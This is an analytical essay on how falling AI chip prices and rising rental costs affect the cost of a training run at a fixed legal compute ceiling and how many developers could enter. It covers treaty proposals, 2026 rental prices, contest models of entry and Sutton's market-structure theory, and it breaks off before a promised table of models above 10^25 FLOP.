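# Falling hardware costs and more entrants at a fixed training-compute ceiling

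## What a training-compute ceiling fixes and what it leaves free

A training-compute ceiling is a rule against training an AI model with more than a stated number of computing operations. Most proposals come from people who fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, and who regard computation as the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily measure. The rule fixes the number of operations but not their price. As chips improve, they deliver more operations per dollar, so the largest permitted run gets cheaper and firms and states that could not afford it at first can afford it later. This affects how much developers spend in total, how quickly others match the leader, and how long the ceiling keeps doing what its designers intended.

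### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. A cluster of chips processes text, images or other data, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times. One complete job of this kind is called a training run.

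Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares a FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. Using more chips shortens a run without changing its FLOP count. On chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, a run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would take about 32 years with one chip, four months with a hundred, and twelve days with a thousand.

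There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general knowledge, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used across all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and the generation of artificial training data. A ceiling doesn't limit whatever is left out of the count. Under the usual convention, a developer could run any number of experiments below the ceiling before the final pre-training run.

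### Thresholds in existing law

Lawmakers already use FLOP counts, but to assign duties to developers rather than to cap training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, introduced the first compute threshold. The AI Act of 2024 provides for another. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have used one too, but the governor vetoed it. A developer who crosses a threshold takes on duties such as reporting, testing the model's capabilities and monitoring for incidents, and may then carry on with a run of any size. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends using thresholds this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

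At the end of November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP for safety rules, arguing that small developers would find compliance harder to afford than large ones. According to EconoTimes, in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the leading models stand at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Under a threshold at 10^25, their developers would have more obligations, the cost of which a rich developer can absorb, and could still train at 10^27, or at 10^28 next year. A ceiling at 10^25 would prohibit runs of either size, however much a developer could pay.

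### The proposed ceilings

Two drafts show what a ceiling might look like in a treaty. One is a 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap. The other appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until someone knows how to make it safe.

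| | 2023 draft treaty | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Allowed under supervision | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| No approval needed | Below 10^21 FLOP | Below 10^22 FLOP |
| What the ban covers | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the line | New training runs above the line |
| Who can move the line | Member states, who review it at least yearly, and later a new agency | The parties, during negotiation or afterwards |

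The 2023 draft and the proposal by Scher and colleagues share the same headline number, but their differences matter more to a forecaster. The 2023 draft would outlaw the use of existing models above the line, whereas Scher and colleagues want to keep today's AI applications available. They would also have a coalition led by the United States and China locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They would restrict research into better algorithms, while the 2023 draft has no comparable ban, so developers under it could keep improving their methods and get more out of each permitted operation. The unit also differs in practice, because the 2023 draft counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on chips working in a less precise 8-bit format.

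A ceiling changes behaviour only if it is set below the amount of compute that developers would otherwise choose. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be far below that amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models already exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. If 10^27 is right for the current leaders, they exceed it by a factor of a thousand.

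### What is in force

No training-compute ceiling is in force anywhere as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace on September 12. President Trump rejected the idea the same weekend, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a limit both countries could verify might be out of reach, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

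The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it along with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It doesn't limit the speed of development or the size of a training run. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

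Later proposals have mostly been for other kinds of limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic and considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, outlined American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve their own successors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into research on new capabilities, for example at 15%. Unlike a fixed ceiling, such a cap allows more compute as hardware prices fall. If a company's stock of compute doubles, the amount it can use for this research also doubles, while a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP stays the same.

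### Leadership as a contest

Forecasting what developers would do under a ceiling requires some explanation of why they spend so much. One account treats AI development as a contest, which in economics is a situation where several parties spend resources to win something, one of them gets most of it, and the others do not get their spending back. Firms lobbying for a single broadcasting licence are in a contest, as are the two sides in a lawsuit.

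Here the contestants are the firms or states that train at the ceiling in the hope of coming out ahead. The prize is the profit or security that the winner gains from leading, beyond what the others get. Companies in second or third place in AI still have customers, and their revenue does not depend on winning, so a forecaster who counted the value of the whole industry as the prize would overstate the incentive to compete.

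It is unclear how large the prize for coming first is. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons to think it could be large. An early leader may gain advantages that outlast its technical lead, such as economies of scale and a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it. And where models compete directly, as in trading or litigation, being slightly better may bring in most of the reward. However, investors in 2026 were considering very high valuations for more than one company at once. Basu cites reports that Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while OpenAI sought money at about $1.4 trillion. Those figures could be separate bets on a single eventual winner, but they fit at least as well with a market in which several firms do very well. In that case, the prize for coming first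 is only part of what each firm is worth.

Economists call a gain of this kind a rent, and they call contestants' spending to win it rent dissipation, often stated as a share of the prize. If n contestants each spend x on a prize worth V, rent dissipation is nx/V, so a value of 1 means that together they have spent as much as the prize is worth. Not all of this money is wasted, since the losers' runs also produce models that people can use. But spending that only duplicates a rival's work benefits society very little, and a ceiling that brings in more contestants could increase this duplication.

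### Access and performance when compute gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues give a simple model of who can train what. An investment of i dollars buys b = H(i) operations, where H depends on the hardware. Those operations yield performance p = A(b), where A depends on the algorithms, so p = A(H(i)). Both H and A improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

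Falling hardware costs have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires a smaller investment, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys higher performance. Because rich and poor actors both benefit from the performance effect, falling costs have not by themselves closed the gap between them. Suppose a leader has ten times the budget of a follower and both pay the same price for compute. When hardware becomes twice as cheap, each can train with twice as much compute, and the leader still has ten times more. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old performance, the leader's performance has improved.

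Leaders have also increased their budgets faster than others. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that compute in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010. AI chips' operations per dollar doubled about every two years, so larger spending must account for most of the difference.

Pilz and colleagues do not analyse a legal limit on compute, but one is easy to add to their equations. With a ceiling of C operations, performance becomes p = A(min(H(i), C)), so a developer gets either the compute it can pay for or the compute the law allows, whichever is smaller. If the same leader starts exactly at the ceiling, cheaper hardware lowers the cost of its run but cannot increase the run's size, while the follower's run keeps growing. Once hardware is ten times cheaper, the follower can also pay for a capped run, meaning one of exactly the size the ceiling allows, and the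 leader's larger budget no longer gives it any advantage in training compute. Actors with smaller budgets reach the ceiling later, as hardware prices fall further. For every developer that has reached it, the ceiling removes the part of the performance effect that comes from hardware, but the access effect continues.

A training-compute ceiling still leaves room for algorithmic progress. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If anything similar holds under a ceiling, capped runs will produce better models each year without using more compute. Developers may not all improve equally. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, but they later drop this assumption, noting that leading developers employ many talented researchers and may keep their discoveries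 private. They also point out that large runs are difficult to engineer. A newcomer that can afford the capped run may therefore still be well behind.

A training-compute ceiling partly resembles what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further gains hardly matter, so smaller actors catch up and the leader has little reason to mind. A legal ceiling lets others catch up in compute in much the same way, but a better model would still be very valuable. The leader therefore has a strong reason to seek an advantage in uncapped inputs, meaning anything that improves an AI system but isn't limited by the ceiling. These include better algorithms and, depending on how the rule is written, may also include data, small experiments and the computation a finished model uses to answer a question.

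### The order of the forecast

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of each capped run but increases the number of contestants paying for one, so total spending can rise or fall. If the full cost of taking part halves, total spending stays the same when the number of contestants doubles, falls when it grows by less, and rises when it grows by more. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the price of a capped run and the other costs of entry, then the number of contestants who would pay them, before predicting the change in total spending.

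Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The catch-up lag is the number of months between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. A short lag makes leadership less valuable, which reduces the number of developers the market can support, so the count of entrants may need to be corrected for the lag.

Where the leader will look for an advantage is best forecast last, because it depends on how many rivals can match its training run and how soon its results become freely available. The forecaster then also has to return to the first step, because if the leader spends heavily on researchers and experiments, its rivals may have to do the same to compete, and the cost of entry can rise while the capped run gets cheaper.

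## Pricing a training run at the ceiling

The price of a capped run depends on how much chip time it takes and what that time costs:

chip-hours = C ÷ (s × u × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × r

C is the ceiling in FLOP, s is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and r is the price of one chip for one hour. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves during a training run. It is always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

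Nvidia's H100 chip came out in 2022 and has well-documented rental prices. Its peak speed is about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price the run costs $1.9 million, and larger runs cost proportionally more.

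| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $1.9 million | 320 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | 694 million | $1.9 billion | 320,000 |

The later calculations all use a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, at which a training run costs $190 million. If the leading developers train at roughly 10^27 FLOP today, this ceiling would constrain them. It would also be very low relative to the hardware they have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that data centre could finish the $190 million run in about two days.

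The run costs $254 million at 30% utilisation and $152 million at 50%. Utilisation can't rise above 100%, so better engineering could reduce the cost from its level at 40% by a factor of 2.5 at most. Any larger fall has to come from the price of chip time. The $190 million also leaves out other entry costs, such as staff, data and experiments.

### The electricity bill

Electricity is a small part of the cost. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GB300s, Nvidia chips much newer than the H100. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. A GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H100 at full load, so a fair estimate for an H100 is 1 kilowatt. Assuming a large industrial customer pays a round 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour.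 That is just under 4% of the $2.74 rent, which normally includes power.

Electricity for the 10^26 run costs about $7 million. Doubling the power price would add another $7 million, whereas the rise in H100 rents during August 2026 alone added about $40 million. A contestant in a country with cheap power therefore saves little on a single run.

Electricity's share of the cost could grow as chips get cheaper. Suppose everything except electricity became ten times cheaper while chips kept using the same energy per operation. The run would cost about $25 million, and electricity would make up more than a quarter of that. Newer chips use less energy per operation, so the true share should be lower, but a forecast of a decade or more still needs a separate line for electricity.

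### How fast the price should fall

The best evidence on the long-run trend comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar spent grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch added up the performance of all the chips sold from 24 models and divided the total by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars.

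If the cost of an operation falls at the same rate, by a factor of 1.49 a year, a training run at the ceiling becomes ten times cheaper in 5.8 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49). The ends of the interval for that rate give 4.5 and 7.5 years.

| Years from now | Cost of the 10^26 run at 36% a year | At 49% a year | At 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 million | $190 million | $190 million |
| 1 | $140 million | $128 million | $114 million |
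| 3 | $76 million | $57 million | $42 million |
| 5 | $41 million | $26 million | $15 million |

These figures are in constant dollars. Without the adjustment for inflation, Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% a year and the tenfold fall takes 6.2 years. The unadjusted figures are better for comparing the run's cost with a budget fixed in nominal dollars.

Two rougher calculations give similar rates. Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, which is also an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years. Its dashboard shows the compute in frontier training runs growing fivefold each year while their cost grows 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 43% more operations every year. All three estimates come from the same organisation and partly from the same data, so neither calculation is a fully independent check, but they do suggest that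 the years since 2023 were not unusual.

Without a ceiling, the leading developers' training costs grow 3.5-fold a year even though chips keep improving, whereas under a ceiling the cost of the largest permitted run falls by about a third a year.

The trend is much less reliable over a year or two. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. A forecaster who starts just after such a jump may wait a long time for the next. Epoch AI derived its interval by resampling the same twelve quarters, so the interval can't reflect the chance that future chip generations will bring smaller gains.

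### What happened to rents in 2026

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026, contrary to the trend of falling hardware costs. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By April 2026 it had risen to $2.10–$2.70.

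Later figures come from other sources. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, put the H100 at $3.28 on September 7, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. The index of completed rentals was $2.74 in October. The table applies these prices to the 10^26 run.

| Date | Kind of price | Per H100-hour | Cost of the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
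| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $118 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $163 million |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn's hourly rate | $3.28 | $228 million |
| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | $190 million |

The rows use different kinds of price, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall error is large. A forecaster who started from $118 million in October 2025 and applied the 49% trend would have expected the run to cost $79 million a year later, less than half its actual cost.

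Blackwell rents rose even faster. The investor Tunguz noted that Ornn's price for a B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. It was $6.75 in early September. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices for November 28 of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, though these may again not be the same measure.

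The market may have since turned again. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX, which rents out part of its capacity, cut its Blackwell price from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Brokers' accounts in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggest that some startups may have committed to more servers than they could use.

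Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, however, said on the company's November 17 earnings call that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, and "up to" describes only the highest renewals. But H100 rents did rise in the last full week of November, so the slump, if it is one, began with the newest and most expensive chips. It is too early to assume falling rents when setting the starting price.

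### Why rents rose while performance per dollar improved

The two series diverge partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the purchase price of whatever chips are new in each quarter, while a rental index tracks the hourly price of one particular chip. When chips are plentiful, the two should still move together because renters can switch from an old chip to a new one that does the same work for less, but renters did not have that option in 2026.

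The shortage began with parts, as memory prices rose several-fold in a year. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. By early 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Developers who couldn't get Blackwell chips competed for H100s, and large AI companies renewed their old leases, which kept those chips off the market. Supply couldn't respond quickly because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

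Most of the new demand came from people using models. Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, use far more computation than a chatbot answering a question, and image and video generation also added to demand. This demand can push up the price of training even if no developer trains a larger model than before. It also helps explain why rents rose most for the newest chips. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 is best suited to running some of the largest models, while an H100 can still be the cheapest choice for training.

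The rental prices above support this. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 would have to do 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 at $2.74 to make training cheaper, but its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is only a little more than twice as high. Although the two prices are six weeks apart and come from different measures, the gap is wide. By purchase price, however, Epoch AI rates the closely related GB200 at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. A contestant could therefore train more cheaply on Blackwell if it buys its chips, but on the H100 if it rents them.

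Chip prices also include the seller's margin on top of its costs. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), so about $25 of every $100 it charged covered the direct cost of what it sold. Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion, so buyers were evidently willing to pay. With margins this wide, chip prices could fall a long way if demand weakened, even without technical progress.

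Hardware prices could also rise. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that higher costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Epoch AI's method would be slow to reflect this because its sales data stop at the end of 2025, it uses one price for the whole life of every chip except the H100 and the closely related H200, and it prices the processor without the server around it. The 49% on its November 2026 dashboard is therefore almost no evidence about the shortage.

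### Which price suits which contestant

A newcomer that wants one run soon should estimate its cost from rental prices, particularly contract prices. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals last at least six months, and large providers prefer leases of a year or more. A newcomer that leases 32,000 H100s for a year to finish in 90 days commits itself to about $770 million. The run itself accounts for only $190 million of that, and the rest is wasted unless the newcomer can use or sublet the chips for the other nine months. It could instead lease 7,900 chips for $190 million, but the run would then take the whole year.

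The purchase price is the right basis for estimating the cost of a run by a firm or state that will keep its chips busy for years. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Spread over four years of constant use, that is 74 cents an hour, which puts the chips' share of the cost of a 10^26 run at about $52 million. The owner also pays for servers, networking, buildings, power and the interest on any loan. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that borrowing costs were rising in late 2026. The owner also needs the money for the chips up front, and 32,000 H100s cost more than $800 million.

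Google and Amazon have a further advantage because they design their own chips and pay little more than the manufacturing cost for them. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Outside customers who rent a v6e also pay Google's margin.

These lower figures cover only what owners pay out, but training a model also costs them the rent they could have earned on the same chips. While rents are high, that lost rent may be close to $190 million, even for a company that bought its chips cheaply. A state that bought chips for security reasons, however, may never consider renting them out, and may treat the run as nearly free.

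A sensible forecast over several years starts from today's rent and uses Epoch AI's range for the rate of decline. High rents encourage companies to build, so a shortage should not last indefinitely, but new supply takes about two years to arrive. If rents stay level for two years and then follow the 49% trend, the tenfold fall takes 7.8 years instead of 5.8.

### Errors that push the estimate up or down

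List prices are most misleading when capacity has sold out. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s, which customers rent without a long contract, as sold out from February to April 2026. Its composite index, which draws partly on cloud providers' prices, stayed at about $2.80 between November and March, while prices for one-year contracts rose by about 40%. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so such figures understate how fast costs are rising in a shortage. They can also make capacity look available when it may not be. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s left, and even 64 were hard to find.

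When chips are easier to get, advertised prices can overstate the cost of a run instead. In mid-October 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, which would put the 10^26 run at $245 million. EconoTimes cautions against comparing this price directly with the $2.74 for completed rentals, because the two samples cover different providers and periods. Still, a buyer of 69 million chip-hours would expect to negotiate a price below the advertised one.

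The number format can change the estimated cost by a factor of two or more. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so pricing a 16-bit run at the 8-bit speed gives $95 million instead of $190 million. If the rule counts every operation equally, whatever its format, $95 million is the right price for a developer able to train in 8-bit, though each of those operations is less precise. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so that an H100 scores the same in either format. Its results are therefore in bit-operations, and reading them as FLOP would underestimate the cost of a 16-bit run by a factor of 16. A chip that has become faster only in 4-bit arithmetic also scores higher on this measure, even though a 16-bit run would go no faster on it. To that extent, 49% a year is too high for a ceiling that developers reach with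 16-bit runs.

Better algorithms improve the result of a capped run but do not make the run cheaper. Many published estimates track the cost of reaching a given capability, which falls as both algorithms and hardware improve. If the compute needed for a result halves every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, and hardware improves by 49% a year, the cost of that result falls tenfold in 1.7 years. A forecaster who applied this rate to the capped run would expect a tenfold fall in its cost, and the newcomers that follow, about four years too early.

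The price customers pay to use a finished model is no better a guide. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents climbed. Phillips attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The hardest error to correct is assuming that today's chip market would carry over to a world with a ceiling. A binding ceiling would end the leaders' largest training runs and free the chips set aside for them. If rents fell by 29%, as SpaceX's did in November, the 10^26 run would cost $135 million. Newcomers would do little to push rents back up, since ten of them with 32,000 H100s each would need about a fifth of the capacity of the largest known data centre. But the leaders might push rents up by using the spare chips to serve customers or run experiments, and customer demand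 drove rents up in 2026. The immediate fall could therefore be small.

In the longer run the effect probably reverses. If a ceiling reduced chip sales, Nvidia and its rivals would earn less and have less reason to invest in new generations of chips. If growth in performance per dollar slowed from 49% to 25% a year, the price of the run would take 10.3 years to fall tenfold. Today's figures may therefore overstate the cost of a capped run in the first year or two of a ceiling and understate it later.

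## Counting who will train at the ceiling

Every company in the Fortune Global 500 has revenue of more than $30 billion a year, so hundreds of firms could afford $190 million for a capped run of 10^26 FLOP. Most of them would have no reason to buy one, so a useful count has to leave out firms that would not expect to get their money back.

### The entry condition

Suppose n equally capable contestants compete for a prize worth V, and one of them wins all of it. Each has a 1-in-n chance of winning, so each expects V/n before costs. Each pays c for the capped run and f for other entry costs, such as staff and experiments. Under free entry, contestants keep joining until one more would expect to lose money, so the field grows as long as

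V/n ≥ c + f

and stops at V ÷ (c + f), rounded down to a whole number.

This example assumes an illustrative prize of $10 billion and illustrative entry costs of $200 million per contestant, not counting the training run. With the run at $190 million, each contestant pays $390 million in total. If 25 enter, each expects to win $400 million and comes out slightly ahead on average. A 26th would reduce expected winnings to about $385 million each, an average loss of about $5 million, so only 25 enter. The table applies the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar to the price of the run and holds everything else constant.

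| Years from now | Capped run | Full cost of entry | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $190 million | $390 million | 25 |
| 1 | $128 million | $328 million | 30 |
| 3 | $57 million | $257 million | 38 |
| 5.8 | $19 million | $219 million | 45 |
| Free hardware | $0 | $200 million | 50 |

The run becomes 90% cheaper in 5.8 years, but the full cost of entry falls by only 44% and the field grows by 80%. Free hardware would only double the field. In general, a free run multiplies the field by about 1 + c/f, so cheaper chips add few entrants when the run is a small part of the cost of entry.

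The prize is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the number of contestants is proportional to it. A $5 billion prize would support 12 contestants at first and 22 after the tenfold fall, while a $20 billion prize would support 51 and then 91. The growth is about 80% either way, so a forecaster can be more confident about the field's percentage growth than about its size.

Real contestants are not equally capable, which lowers the count. Suppose five established developers are each three times as likely to win as any newcomer. With m newcomers, each newcomer's chance of winning is 1/(15 + m). Ten newcomers then enter at today's price and 30 after the tenfold fall, so the field grows from 15 to 35 instead of from 25 to 45. Overconfidence raises the count. At today's price, 30 equally capable contestants would enter instead of 25 if everyone overestimated the prize by 20%, and all of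 them would lose money on average.

### How large the other entry costs are

The limit of 50 comes entirely from the $200 million of other entry costs, so that figure deserves at least as much scrutiny as the price of chips. Much of that money also pays for computation. Before a developer starts a model's final training run, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases.

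*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on research computing at three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12.3% of $216 million and 22.6% of $141 million. The Chinese totals come from documents the companies published before going public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP counts, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost. Without that model, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

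If a developer training at the ceiling split its computing budget the same way, it would spend far more than $200 million on other computing alongside a $190 million training run.

| Final runs' share of research computing | Other research computing | Contestants, run at $190 million | Contestants, run at $19 million | Contestants, free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $650 million | 11 | 14 | 15 |
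| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $1.35 billion | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $1.79 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These counts leave out staff, but they are probably still too low. A final run ten times larger does not require ten times as many experiments, and a follower can do much less research than OpenAI. Smaller companies' spending is a better guide to the minimum. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first six. Subtracting the final runs and scaling up to a full year gives combined totals of roughly $210 million for MiniMax and $465 million for Z.ai. These figures are uncertain, since Denain and Wu's twelve-month total for MiniMax is slightly lower than Epoch AI's total for nine of those months.

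An assumption of $200 million therefore suits a lean follower, but a developer that wants to lead would need much more. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, which rest on press reports of the company's projections, include $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except serving customers. If every contestant had to spend that $7 billion, a $10 billion prize would support only one.

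Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of rivals' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), learning from rivals has not removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs.

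Cheaper hardware also lowers the price of experiments, a saving that the figure of 50 does not include. If half of the $200 million paid for computing and that half became ten times cheaper, entry would cost $129 million and 77 contestants would join. But this assumes that developers would run the same experiments as before and keep the savings. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Part of that went to serving customers, but the company clearly did not spend less as chips improved. Under a ceiling, holding other entry costs level in dollars is a cautious assumption, and they may well rise.

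### Sutton's two kinds of industry

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explained why a few firms dominate some industries however large the market becomes. In one kind of industry, every firm spends roughly the same amount to start, such as the cost of an efficiently sized factory. A larger market then has room for more firms, and the industry fragments. In the other kind, a firm can attract customers by spending more than its rivals on research, quality or advertising. A larger market makes such spending more worthwhile and rivals have to match it, so the cost of competing rises with the market. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Salt and sugar were closer to the first kind, while industries that advertised heavily, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, stayed concentrated even in large countries.

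Under the entry condition, doubling the prize to $20 billion increases the field from 25 to 51 contestants if entry still costs $390 million. If contestants respond by doubling their spending, the field stays at 25.

Without a ceiling, AI resembles Sutton's second kind of industry, with frontier training costs rising about 3.5-fold a year. An Epoch AI essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek explains that greater efficiency can raise spending because, when each operation achieves more, a very large run should produce a better model than before, so a leader has more reason to pay for one. In the example, a run whose cost started at $190 million and grew 3.5-fold a year would leave room for 11 contestants after one year, three after two years and one after three. Under the ceiling, there would be room for 30 after one year and 38 after three. In reality, the uncapped field has not shrunk so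 quickly, because investors' estimates of the prize have also grown.

Model counts fit the same pattern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts the models released each year that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model released by then. There were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. This number did not grow steadily, even though spending on AI rose enormously over those years. The number of models above any fixed compute threshold did grow. For example, the number above 10^24 FLOP went from none to 19.

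A ceiling makes the final run a fixed cost, which moves part of AI towards Sutton's first kind of industry, but contestants can still outspend each other on researchers, data and experiments. If that competition raised other entry costs from $200 million to $371 million, entry would again cost $390 million even after the price of the run fell tenfold, and the number of contestants would return to 25. Whether a ceiling fragments the industry therefore depends on how much a contestant can gain by spending more on uncapped inputs.

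Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), adds that heavy research spending does not always concentrate an industry. Where customers need quite different products, a firm that outspends everyone on one of them gains few buyers for the others. AI developers could specialize by language, profession or scientific field, but so far the leaders sell general models that compete across most of these markets.

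### Developers above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list runs to mid-2025. Sorting the models by release date and developer gives the following running totals.

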